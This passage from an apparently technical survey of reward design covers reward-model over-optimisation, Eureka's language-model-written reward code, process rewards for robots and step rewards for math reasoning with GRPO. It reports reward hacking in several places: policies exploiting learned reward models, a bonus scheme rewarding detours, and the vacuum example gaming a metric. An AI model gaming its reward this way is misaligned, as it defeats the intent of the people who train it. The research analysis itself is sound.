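They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

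There is strong evidence that the gain grows roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain ln M explained 99.0 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted that proxy slightly better than the square root did. The square root had a statistically clear advantage only for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues used no human preferences and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, but a calculation that approximates such training gave the same pattern.

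Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by about 1.0. If the law continued to hold, an equal further gain would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The law also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, so 500 times as many comparisons justify a budget larger by only about 6.2. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

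Designers have also tried to improve the reward model by retraining it, merging several trained models, and separating out the part of the reward that a policy can exploit, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting a single bias redirects the optimisation pressure elsewhere, so fixing one flaw may not be enough. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the finished system with fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, whatever its reward score.

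### A dense reward from a robot's own successes

Rewards can also be learned without human comparisons. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) start with a sparse reward of 1 for completing a task and learn a *process reward*, which gives feedback at every step. Similar step-level rewards exist for mathematical reasoning.

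Their method sorts a robot's past episodes into successes and failures and asks how often each action in each state occurs in the two groups. The reward for a step is

task reward + λ × ln(w⁺/w⁻),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the frequencies of that step in successes and failures, and λ is a weight. The program limits the logarithm to between −β and β.

Suppose the task is to put a bowl on a plate, and λ is 0.1. If the gripper approaches the bowl in 40 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, that step earns 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. If the gripper heads for a drawer in 5 percent of successes and 50 percent of failures, that step loses about 0.23.

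Counting fails on camera images, as it did on video-game screens, so a network learns to predict whether each step came from a successful or failed episode. If it gives a step a probability f of coming from a success, f/(1 − f) serves as the ratio. For f = 0.8 this is 4, as in the example. The network keeps training as new episodes arrive.

Tsao and colleagues proved that the added reward leaves the best policy for the task unchanged if actions always have the same result. In that case, a step that once led to success can do so again, so steering towards it is safe. The proof does not hold in an unpredictable environment, where a lucky outcome could make a bad habit look like progress. Their experiments also depart from the theorem by using one network for all time steps, whereas the theorem uses separate frequencies for each.

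They applied the method mainly to robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations but performed unreliably. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, it reached success rates above 80 percent, and it either learned faster or finished with a higher success rate than the other reward methods they tried, including random network distillation. On three further tasks, it quickly reached about 90 percent while the alternatives did not improve. With π₀, a robot control model with 3.3 billion parameters, it reached 90 percent success in about half as many steps as training on the task reward alone required.

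The tests on a physical arm were putting toy corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth, with a person signalling each success. The arm exceeded 80 percent success on all three tasks. Training on the success signal alone did not improve the policy on the first two. Each measurement is an average over 20 attempts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between improving and not improving is clear.

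The method is close to a modern form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the robot's. Here the robot's own successes replace the expert's behaviour, and more are added as the robot improves. When Tsao and colleagues kept the initial set of successes fixed, the robot learned less well on the kitchen tasks. When they gave a learner 200 successful demonstrations and started its policy from scratch, the method did no better than the older method, perhaps because the demonstrations already covered two fairly simple tasks.

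Without any successes, every step would get the same lowest score and the robot would have no guidance. All the reported experiments avoided this by starting with a pretrained policy or demonstrations.

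## Reward code written by a language model in Eureka

A reward model is a neural network, so nobody can read it or correct a single term by hand. Hand-written rewards are readable but take many training runs to tune. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the reward as a short computer program, then revise it based on the training results. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is weak by current standards, but later systems still build on the design.

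### The search step by step

Eureka starts by giving GPT-4 three pieces of text. One is a sentence that describes the task, such as "To open the cabinet door". Another is the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available variables, such as the positions of the fingertips, which a script extracts automatically. The third is general advice, the same for every task, which includes returning each term of the reward separately as well as the total. The prompt contains no sample rewards. The search then repeats these steps:

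1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, each independently of the others.
2. Each program that runs without errors trains one policy in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics cards and can speed up learning as much as a thousandfold.
3. A *task metric* scores each policy. This is a formula that a person has supplied, for example whether the drawer is open by more than 0.39 metres.
4. Eureka picks the program with the highest score and compiles a report on its training. The report lists the value of every reward term, and of the metric, at ten points during the run.
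5. GPT-4 receives that program and its report, along with some advice on reading the numbers, and writes 16 new versions.

Writing 16 programs at once guards against faulty code. If each program had an independent 70 percent chance of crashing, all 16 would crash about once in 300 rounds. In every task that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program from the first round worked.

The search stops after five rounds and returns the program with the highest score from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task, so one task could use up to 400 training runs (5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 programs per round).

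### What GPT-4 wrote

In one task, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. One of the generated rewards was

0.5 × e^(−30d) + 0.3 × e^(−10m) − 0.2 × P.

Here d measures the mismatch between the object's orientation and the target, and m is the distance in metres from the object to the nearest fingertip. An object in the right orientation earns the full 0.5 from the first term, one that is 30 degrees off earns 0.3, and one that is 90 degrees off earns less than 0.01. The second term rewards the hand for keeping a finger close to the object. In an earlier version, GPT-4 added the raw distance m to the reward, which rewarded the fingers for staying away from the object, and the revision corrected this.

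P is meant to penalize spinning too fast. It is 0 up to a speed of 0.5, and above that it is e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which shrinks as the speed rises. An object spinning at 0.6 loses 0.12 points, while one spinning at 2 loses 0.0001, so the term does nearly the opposite of what its name suggests. Eureka doesn't check terms against their names and keeps whatever program scores best. In another example from the same task, GPT-4 added a penalty of the same shape, and the number of consecutive targets the hand reached rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each score came from one training run, so the rise may have been due to chance.

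The code is at least short enough for a person to spot such mistakes. By contrast, the expert-written reward that Ma and colleagues print for a block-pushing task is cluttered with commented-out lines, which they interpret as signs of trial and error.

### Why the training report matters

In one task, a humanoid had to run as fast as possible, and the report guided GPT-4's revision of the reward. The best reward in the second round was e^v + e^h, where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. The report showed, as the metric alone could not, that the speed term climbed from about 1 to 204 during training while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 changed the terms to e^(v/5) and e^(h/10), which brought them to similar sizes, and added a penalty for large motor commands. The robot's speed rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

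When Ma and colleagues removed the reward terms from the feedback report to the language model and left only the task metric, the average score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 percent. The loss was larger for robots with many joints. They also found that two rounds of 16 programs did better than a single round of 32, so revising programs helped more than generating extra first attempts. With the weaker model GPT-3.5, scores fell but still matched or beat those from the expert rewards on most of the nine tasks.

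### The comparison with experts

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym, and the other 20 required a pair of robot hands to do things like open scissors or pour from a kettle. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the *expert* rewards, which were shaped rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks, and with the *sparse* reward, which was the task metric itself.

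Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, for a total of 24 of 29, or 83 percent. The abstract describes this as outperforming experts on 83 percent of the tasks, but that figure appears to include ties.

The average improvement was 52 percent on a scale that puts the sparse reward at 0 and the expert reward at 1:

(Eureka − sparse) / |expert − sparse|.

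If the sparse reward led to success in 10 percent of attempts, the expert reward in 50 percent and Eureka's in 70 percent, Eureka would score 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which counts as a 50 percent improvement over the expert reward. The score exaggerates differences when the expert reward is barely better than the sparse one. On the cabinet task, one Eureka reward scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Because of the lower limit, the average doesn't show how far Eureka fell below the sparse reward on any task where it did worse.

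The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage in the comparison. Eureka had an advantage too, because its programs were selected with the same metric used for the comparison. The main results use the best of five searches for each task, but Ma and colleagues trained the final reward five more times so that a single lucky training run could not decide the result.

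GPT-4 does not seem to have copied the experts' rewards. On the Isaac Gym tasks, most of its rewards correlated only weakly with theirs, and a few of the best correlated negatively (−0.30 for the cabinet reward that scored 11.98). L2R, an older system in which a language model could only combine ready-made reward terms, performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on difficult ones.

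Eureka can also start from an expert's reward. In the kettle task, policies trained with the expert's reward succeeded 11 percent of the time, and those trained with GPT-4's revision succeeded 91 percent. The revision used the same distances between hands, kettle and bucket, but rescaled and reweighted them. On every task Ma and colleagues tried, starting from the expert's reward did better than using that reward unchanged or running ordinary Eureka. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

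### Spinning a pen

Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to teach the simulated hand to spin a pen between its fingers. They had Eureka write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy with it. They then continued training that policy with the same reward, but replaced the random targets with a fixed sequence of orientations that makes up one spin.

The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row, though only in simulation. Neither the policy from the first stage nor a policy trained from scratch on the spinning sequence with the same reward could complete one cycle. The reward was therefore not enough without the curriculum, which a person had designed. The comparison did not include a hand-written reward with the same curriculum, so it is less clear whether Eureka's reward was necessary.

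### What a person still has to supply

The main thing left to specify is the task metric. For the 29 tasks, the benchmark designers had already written it, usually as one line of code, such as a limit on the distance between an object and its target. Such a metric is much easier to write than a dense reward because it only has to test for success, not guide the learner towards it.

Even so, short specifications can be wrong. In the official description of the DoorOpenInward task, the goal is to close an open door, but the task's metric counts a success when the door handles are far apart, which apparently means the door is open. Eureka gave GPT-4 the description but used the metric to choose among the reward programs GPT-4 wrote.

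Eureka also needs a simulator whose variables have names that code can refer to, and enough computing power for hundreds of training runs. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards, so the five searches for a task could take almost five days. A single Eureka search uses up to 80 training runs, while the Claude agent that tuned a four-legged robot's reward used more than 70 in total.

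On the two-handed tasks, policies learned faster on average with Eureka's rewards than with the experts'. This comparison of sample efficiency counts only the experience used with the finished reward, not the experience used to test programs that the search discarded. The experts must have discarded versions too, but nobody recorded how many. The trade between human effort and computing is unusually easy to see in Eureka because its search has a fixed budget.

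### If the metric is a poor proxy

A search like this optimises twice. Each policy learns to maximise one generated reward, and the search then selects among the rewards by the metric. This selection can lead to hacking of the metric even though no policy trains on it. Suppose the metric for the robot vacuum is the weight of dust it collects. Most of the 400 reward programs might produce a robot that cleans the floor normally. If just one teaches the robot to tip out its bag and sweep the dust up again, that program gets the highest score. GPT-4 then receives it as the example for the next round, and the other programs are discarded.

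The running task showed a milder version of this. Its metric measured speed, not whether the robot ran in a stable or natural way. Ma and colleagues therefore tried replacing the automatic report with a person's comments, with only one program per round. The first reward produced something like a forward squat jump, so the person asked for running. With the second reward, the robot waddled with its torso close to the ground, and with the third it hopped on one foot. The fourth reward dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it to be restored.

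Twenty students then watched two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the best robot from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. The test compared only two policies, but it shows that the reward with the highest score on the metric did not produce the robot people liked best. Training the preferred robot also took four comments from someone who watched it after each round, which is the work that Eureka was meant to remove.

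### A second test, with and without a human metric

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran a newer release of Eureka on five tasks. They repeated the search ten times per task, then trained policies again with the resulting rewards, using random seeds that the search had not used. They also tested their own system, LEARN-Opt, in which the language model writes the metric as well as the reward. A person describes the robot and the task in plain language, and the model writes three scoring programs. Each program ranks the candidate rewards, and a majority vote picks the winner.

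| Task and measure | Simulator's default reward | Eureka, average search | Eureka, best search | LEARN-Opt, average search | LEARN-Opt, best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hovering (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged running (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
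| Humanoid running (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet (share of steps with the drawer open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Eureka's best search beat the default reward on four of the five tasks, but its average search did worse than the default on all five. The 2023 results also came from the best of several searches, so the two sets of results are consistent. Someone who can run only one search should expect a reward worse than an expert's. Some of the wins are also small. The humanoid scores of 5.90 and 5.79 differ by much less than the variation between training runs, and picking the best of ten searches by the same measure inflates the winner's score.

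The test was not a strict replication, because Cardenoso and Caarls used gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, with eight programs per round instead of 16, and a different simulator because NVIDIA had retired Isaac Gym. They attribute Eureka's failure on the cabinet task to the source code excerpt, which they say did not give the model what it needed to connect the variables with the goal. Their own system instead used written descriptions, which they had to compile partly from the source code.

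Without a human metric, LEARN-Opt did about as well as Eureka, which is encouraging for tasks where nobody knows how to write one. But when Cardenoso and Caarls gave LEARN-Opt the human metrics, its average result across searches improved on hovering (from a distance of 0.75 to 0.46) and four-legged running (from a speed of 5.30 to 7.01). The average changed little on the cabinet and the humanoid, and got worse on the pole. A good metric seems to make the search more dependable on some tasks, even if the best of ten searches doesn't need one. They also needed the human metrics to check whether the model's own metrics had worked.

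Some of the rewards were overfitted, like the ones in the food-and-water experiment. LEARN-Opt's best cabinet reward kept the drawer open for 82 percent of steps with the random seed used in the search, but for only 52 percent with four new seeds. Someone who needs one good policy can keep the one from the first seed, but that doesn't help someone who wants to reuse the reward on another robot.

Cardenoso and Caarls describe two other systems. ORSO divides a limited training budget among the candidate rewards according to how promising they look, and Text2Reward revises its code using human feedback.

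These studies provide little evidence from physical robots. Cardenoso and Caarls worked only in simulation. Ma and colleagues mention a preliminary experiment in which a real robot hopped using a policy trained on a Eureka reward, but they report no measurements. They expect the usual methods for moving policies from simulation to reality to work, since other projects have used them with Isaac Gym. The simulated physics still has to be right, and getting it right took most of the effort on the Rubik's Cube project.

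### Potentials built from pictures

Eureka's rewards replace the task reward, so the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy does not apply to them. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) kept the task reward and used a vision language model's judgements only to build a potential. Their method works from camera images, so it doesn't need variables that code can refer to.

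The robot first explores without guidance, and the program stores images of what happens. It then picks pairs of images at random and asks a *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text, which one is closer to the goal. A network learns a score r for each image from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula described above. The potential is

Φ = 0.9 × 1/(1 + e^(−r)),

which always lies between 0 and 0.9. Moving from an image with r = −2 to one with r = 2 raises the potential from 0.11 to 0.79. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the step into the goal still earns a positive total. Each time the network learns from new answers, the program recalculates the shaping rewards of all the steps it has stored.

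Errors in the potential can slow learning but cannot change the best policy, so Müller and Kudenko could use small models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, each of which runs on a single graphics card. The models were often wrong. They chose correctly 75.3, 70.2 and 60.4 percent of the time on three tasks in a simulated kitchen. On four tasks with objects on a table, they were right 59.4 (pressing a button), 54.7 (opening a window), 48.5 (opening a door) and 47.7 percent of the time (opening a drawer). Always choosing the same position would have been right 49.5 percent of the time. In the table tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time, although each image appeared equally often in both positions.

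On the five tasks where the model beat chance, the potential sped up learning compared with the sparse reward, though less reliably in the kitchen. It beat a human-written dense reward on the button task but helped only slightly on the door and drawer tasks. Adding the learned score directly to the task reward, as an earlier method would, interfered with learning on the button task and two of the kitchen tasks, including one where 70 percent of the choices were correct. Each result is an average of five training runs.

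In another test on the door task, a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate replaced the model, with 20 runs for each setting. Learning was clearly faster once 60 percent of the answers were correct. When every answer was wrong, the robot at first learned more slowly than with the sparse reward but later did better, perhaps because even a bad potential made it explore more.

People contributed a sentence describing each goal and some adjustments. Müller and Kudenko reworded the descriptions of two kitchen tasks, extended the kitchen prompt, and removed coloured markers from the images. They also relied on the simulator to give 1 point for every step in which the object was at its goal. A simulator can detect this directly, but on a physical robot someone has to provide the signal.

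## Final-answer and step-by-step rewards in mathematical reasoning

When a math problem has a known numerical answer, a short program can compare it with a language model's answer and award 1 or 0. Researchers call training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. This reward is easy to compute but sparse, because it arrives only once, after a solution of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Many researchers have therefore tried to reward the steps of a solution as well. Step rewards often make each training update more useful, but some take so much computation that training without them makes more progress on the same computing budget.

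### The rules behind DeepSeek-R1

The best-known example of training on verifiable rewards is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had been trained only to predict text. The reward came from two rules, neither of which checked whether the reasoning was sound. One gave points for a correct final answer, which the model had to write in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. The other gave points for putting the reasoning between prescribed markers.

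According to its report, DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model here because the policy might hack it in a long training run, and because it would need extra computing and complicate the training system. DeepSeek also tried a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. It dropped this approach because it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and because the policy learns to exploit the scores. The process reward model did help to pick the best of several finished answers. For requests such as writing, where no rule can check the result, DeepSeek kept reward models trained on human preferences.

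### How GRPO turns answers into credit

Much of this work uses *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, the verifier scores them, and each answer gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A = (R − R̄) / (s + ε).

Each answer's weight is (R − R̄)/(s + ε), where R is the answer's reward, R̄ and s are the group's average reward and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 2 of 8 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers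 less likely, in proportion to the size of these weights. If 7 of the 8 are correct, the weights are +0.38 and −2.65, because an answer with the rarer result always gets the larger weight in absolute value.

Every token in an answer gets the same score. If only the last line of a solution is wrong, all the correct lines before it still get −0.58, and if a flawed solution reaches the right answer by luck, all its mistakes get +1.73. The policy also learns nothing from a group when all eight answers receive the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. A policy that solves a problem 5 percent of the time fails all eight attempts in 66 percent of groups. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, all the sampled answers were wrong on 45.6 percent of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. After one pass through the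 training data, the figure was still 39.9 percent. On a harder collection, it fell only from 82.9 to 78.2 percent.

### Who or what judges a step

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), then trained a process reward model to predict the labels. They used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. Few projects can afford so many labels, and most later work scores steps automatically.

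If the training problems come with worked solutions, a program can check the model's steps against them. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, did this for a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for answers that ran much too long. The trained model solved 63.7 percent of the test problems, compared with 53.8 percent for a model rewarded only for final answers. GRPO still gave each answer one score, so the benefit cannot have come from crediting the right tokens. It probably came from distinguishing nearly correct answers from nonsense when all five answers in a group were wrong.

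The reasoning did not improve along with the accuracy. In a sample of 45 questions, the step-rewarded model gave 10 logically valid solutions, compared with 18 from the model trained on final answers. The model trained on a reward of nine parts steps to one part final answer did best, with 27 valid solutions, and it solved 61.1 percent of the full test set. With only 45 questions and one accuracy figure per reward, small differences between the mixtures are weak evidence that one is better than another.

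Implicit process rewards need neither step-by-step labels nor worked solutions. PRIME trains a reward model only on whether final answers are correct. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under that model and its probability under a reference model. A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 gets a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, while a token with a lower probability under the trained model than under the reference gets a negative reward.

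One can also score a partial solution by having the policy complete it several times. If 3 of 4 attempts reach the right answer, the partial solution has an estimated value of 0.75. A step that raises the value from 0.25 to 0.75 gets a reward of 0.5, and a step that then lowers it to 0 gets −0.75. This *Monte Carlo reward* has the form of potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential. It needs only the verifier to check the answers, but the policy has to generate the extra completions.

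### Counting every token

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether the endings are worth the computation they require, using 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, counting discarded ones, and also compared methods at equal training time. They *preregistered* each study by writing down its hypotheses and main comparisons before running it, though in internal files rather than a public registry. Of the 34 plans, 27 did not change after their main runs began, and six of the other seven changed only in comments.

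The central test used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. At each update, the model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. To compute the step reward, Singh and colleagues cut every answer at five points and had the model write four endings from each cut. Each ending was on average about half as long as an answer, so the 20 endings were together about ten times as long as the answer itself, and endings made up 91 percent of all generated tokens. A limit of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates with the final-answer reward alone, but only 50 with the step reward.

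After the same number of updates, the step reward led by 1.5 percentage points on problems the model had not trained on. At equal tokens it trailed by 14.3 points. At equal training time it trailed by 7.8, a smaller gap because a computer can write endings in large batches more cheaply than it can train on them. Writing fewer endings per cut narrowed both gaps without closing them, as a repeat with twelve new random seeds found:

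| Reward | Accuracy at the token budget | Gap at equal tokens | Gap at equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | about 41% | – | – |
| Steps, 1 ending per cut | 34.3% | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Steps, 2 endings per cut | 29.9% | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Steps, 4 endings per cut | 26.3% | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The ranking was the same on three Qwen3 models, where the step reward with four endings trailed by 8 to 10 points at the same number of tokens.

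Because 50 updates may be too few for any method, Singh and colleagues also trained four versions for as long as GRPO needed to use up its token budget, with answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 380. The version with four endings per cut finished 3.3 points behind GRPO, and one that also trained on the endings finished 5.2 points behind. The version with one ending per cut trailed by 1.1 points, as did one that took four training steps on every batch. The uncertainty range for the single-ending version runs from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead, so it may have been as good as GRPO.

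They also tried a step reward that used no endings. A simple regression, refitted at every update, predicted the value of a partial solution from the network's internal activations. Over 24 seeds, one form of this reward finished 0.4 points behind GRPO with the same number of tokens, and another finished 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the regression added almost a quarter to the training time, and with the same training time the two forms trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

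Researchers often vet a new reward with less computation by checking, on a fixed batch of answers, whether its update points in the direction that raises accuracy. The Monte Carlo reward passed this check, with an agreement of 0.84 (where 1 is perfect) with an independent estimate of that direction. Shuffling the step scores within each answer reduced this to about zero. But when Singh and colleagues gave the step reward a high weight in a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent while agreement stayed above 0.96. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a low weight. They interpreted this as over-optimisation, the same problem that Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

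The size of the deficit depends on the set-up. With the 380-token limit, 73 percent of the model's initial answers were cut off, so every run partly learned to finish within the limit. With a 768-token limit, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points instead of 14.3. Singh and colleagues also adapted published methods to their own training program instead of reproducing them, so a more efficient design could do better.

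### Cheaper step rewards

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, made the endings very short. They divide a solution into segments at points where the model is most uncertain about its next token. At the end of each segment they make the model stop reasoning and answer immediately, eight times, with a limit of for example 16 tokens per attempt. The share of correct answers is the potential Φ. Each segment then earns

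R + 0.3 × (γΦ′ − Φ),

where R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and Φ and Φ′ are the potentials before and after the segment. The factor γ is close to 1 for a short segment and falls to 0.9 for a long one. If a segment raises the potential from 5/8 to 7/8, the part in brackets is up to 0.25 for a short segment and 0.16 for a long one. The model therefore gets less credit for the same progress if it uses more words.

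Because γ depends on length, the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell does not apply. Ai and colleagues deliberately give it up because they want the best policy to shift towards shorter solutions. They prove that a correct answer still always receives a higher total reward than a wrong one if the weight, here 0.3, is below 0.5. With γ at 0.7, the segment in the example would lose 0.01 points despite making real progress, and accuracy collapsed in their experiments when the lower limit on γ was 0.7.

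An earlier method, MRT, gave every segment of a solution a bonus of R − Φ, the final reward minus the potential. A correct solution earns a bonus of 0.9 for passing through a state with a potential of 0.1, but only 0.1 for passing through one with a potential of 0.9. A policy can therefore earn more by entering low-potential states and then recovering, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent earned more by riding away from its goal and back. When Ai and colleagues trained with MRT's reward, the share of segments that lowered the potential jumped late in training, whereas it declined steadily with their own reward.

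Ai and colleagues tested SHAPE on two models with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 2.6, 3.8 and 3.1 points higher than with GRPO, and the answers were 23 to 32 percent shorter. SHAPE needs much less extra computation than the method in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. Eight segments with eight attempts of 16 tokens add about 1,000 tokens per answer, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models' answers averaged roughly 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. However, the comparison with GRPO does not fully account for this extra computation. Ai and colleagues report 17 percent more training time, but that figure compares SHAPE using eight segments with SHAPE using one, and they did not give GRPO the extra time. They also do not report how much results vary between training runs. Comparing the methods with equal training budgets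 would still leave out one benefit of SHAPE, which is that shorter answers save computation every time someone uses the finished model.

VeriGate instead uses a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and only when GRPO has nothing to learn from. If some of the eight answers are right and some wrong, training proceeds as usual. If all are wrong, the reward model scores their steps, and each token gets credit for its own step and all later steps in the same answer. VeriGate then normalizes these credits by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

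When each step's reward is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, early steps and long answers have an advantage whatever their quality. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the first step of a ten-step answer can collect up to 10 points and the last at most 1. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to all these totals changes nothing. The proof doesn't cover a habit that raises every step's score by the same amount, because that adds more to the totals of early steps.

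Giving the verifier priority does seem to protect against reward hacking. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the reward model's scores alone, combined into one number per answer, it solved 14.2 percent of a 500-problem test, compared with 39.8 percent for GRPO. The reward model's score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. Wrong answers with high scores tended to be longer and have more steps. A second reward model, not used in training, scored these policies much lower than VeriGate's.

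VeriGate's headline accuracy gains, about 20 percent for the smaller model and 12 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters, are averages of relative gains over six tests. In percentage points, the average gains were 3.0 and 1.6. On one test the larger model went from about two correct answers out of 30 to three, which counts as a 50 percent gain. Dr. GRPO, another method that uses only final answers, did better than plain GRPO on the smaller model and cut VeriGate's lead to about 1.2 points. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how much computing the reward model uses. It only has to read answers, which takes less computing than writing endings, but it is almost five times as large as the smaller policy, and at the start of training it has to read the answers to nearly half the problems.

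### Does model size explain the disagreement?

These results conflict less than they seem to. The gains from SHAPE and VeriGate were measured over a fixed number of training steps, and the Monte Carlo reward also beat GRPO in that kind of comparison. Nobody has yet tested SHAPE or VeriGate with equal tokens and equal training time.

Model size is a weak explanation for the remaining differences in results, because the studies used models of similar sizes. VeriGate's smaller model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Singh and colleagues also used for their main test. In a separate set of 43 runs on the 7-billion-parameter version, Singh and colleagues found no step-reward setting that beat GRPO's average gain. The benefit per update may shrink as models grow, since it was about 10 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model of Palandye and colleagues, 3.0 for VeriGate's smaller model and 1.6 for its larger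 one. But the methods differ, and SHAPE's gains do not follow this trend. All of these models are far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

The amount of extra text generated to compute step rewards looks more important. The Monte Carlo reward with four endings per cut added about ten times the length of the answer, while SHAPE added perhaps a quarter of the answer's length. Step rewards are also more likely to be worth the extra computation when answers are long, because short test endings then add relatively little and a single score for thousands of tokens is a poorer guide.

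### Choosing the problems instead

Singh and colleagues also tested a way to choose training problems that uses almost no extra tokens. Before each update, their program predicted the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems, using a regression on the network's internal activations after it had read the problem. It then trained the model on the six problems with predictions nearest 50 percent and two others chosen at random. This is a curriculum, as in the Rubik's Cube project, but the program chooses from a fixed collection of problems.

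At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B (averaged over 54 seeds) and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B (60 seeds). At equal training time, the gains fell to 1.0 and 0.5 points because reading the candidates takes time. Both gains also appeared on 1,543 problems that no earlier study had used for evaluation. The gain disappeared when the program chose eight of the same 24 candidates at random, so it came from the choice and not from moving through the collection faster. Dynamic sampling, which generates answers first and discards the groups with identical results, lost 1.8 points because the discarded answers also used up the budget.

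The other four models did not gain significantly from the same collection. Selecting problems that the model solves about 50 percent of the time increased the share of groups with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 points in every setting at the standard learning rate, but the largest increases did not bring the largest gains. The gains depended on how hard the candidate problems were for the model. Selection helped when the model was likely to fail most of the candidates, so that training moved towards easier problems, but not when it was likely to solve most of them and training moved towards harder ones.

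Singh and colleagues formed this explanation after seeing the first results, then tested it with six preregistered predictions. Five held, but four of those predicted no gain, which was the more common result anyway. In the most convincing tests, which kept the model and the collection fixed, targeting problems with a 25 percent chance of success removed the gain on both models.

The gain came mainly from faster learning. With selection, the two models reached GRPO's final accuracy using 78 percent of the tokens. In a longer run on Qwen3-0.6B, the lead fell from 1.9 points at the normal budget to 0.5 at twice the budget. Doubling GRPO's learning rate on that model closed the gap. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a learning rate that started at twice the usual value and fell to zero brought GRPO within half a point. Without tuning the learning rate, a designer would have credited the curriculum with an improvement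 that changing the rate could also have provided.

### What counts as a correct answer

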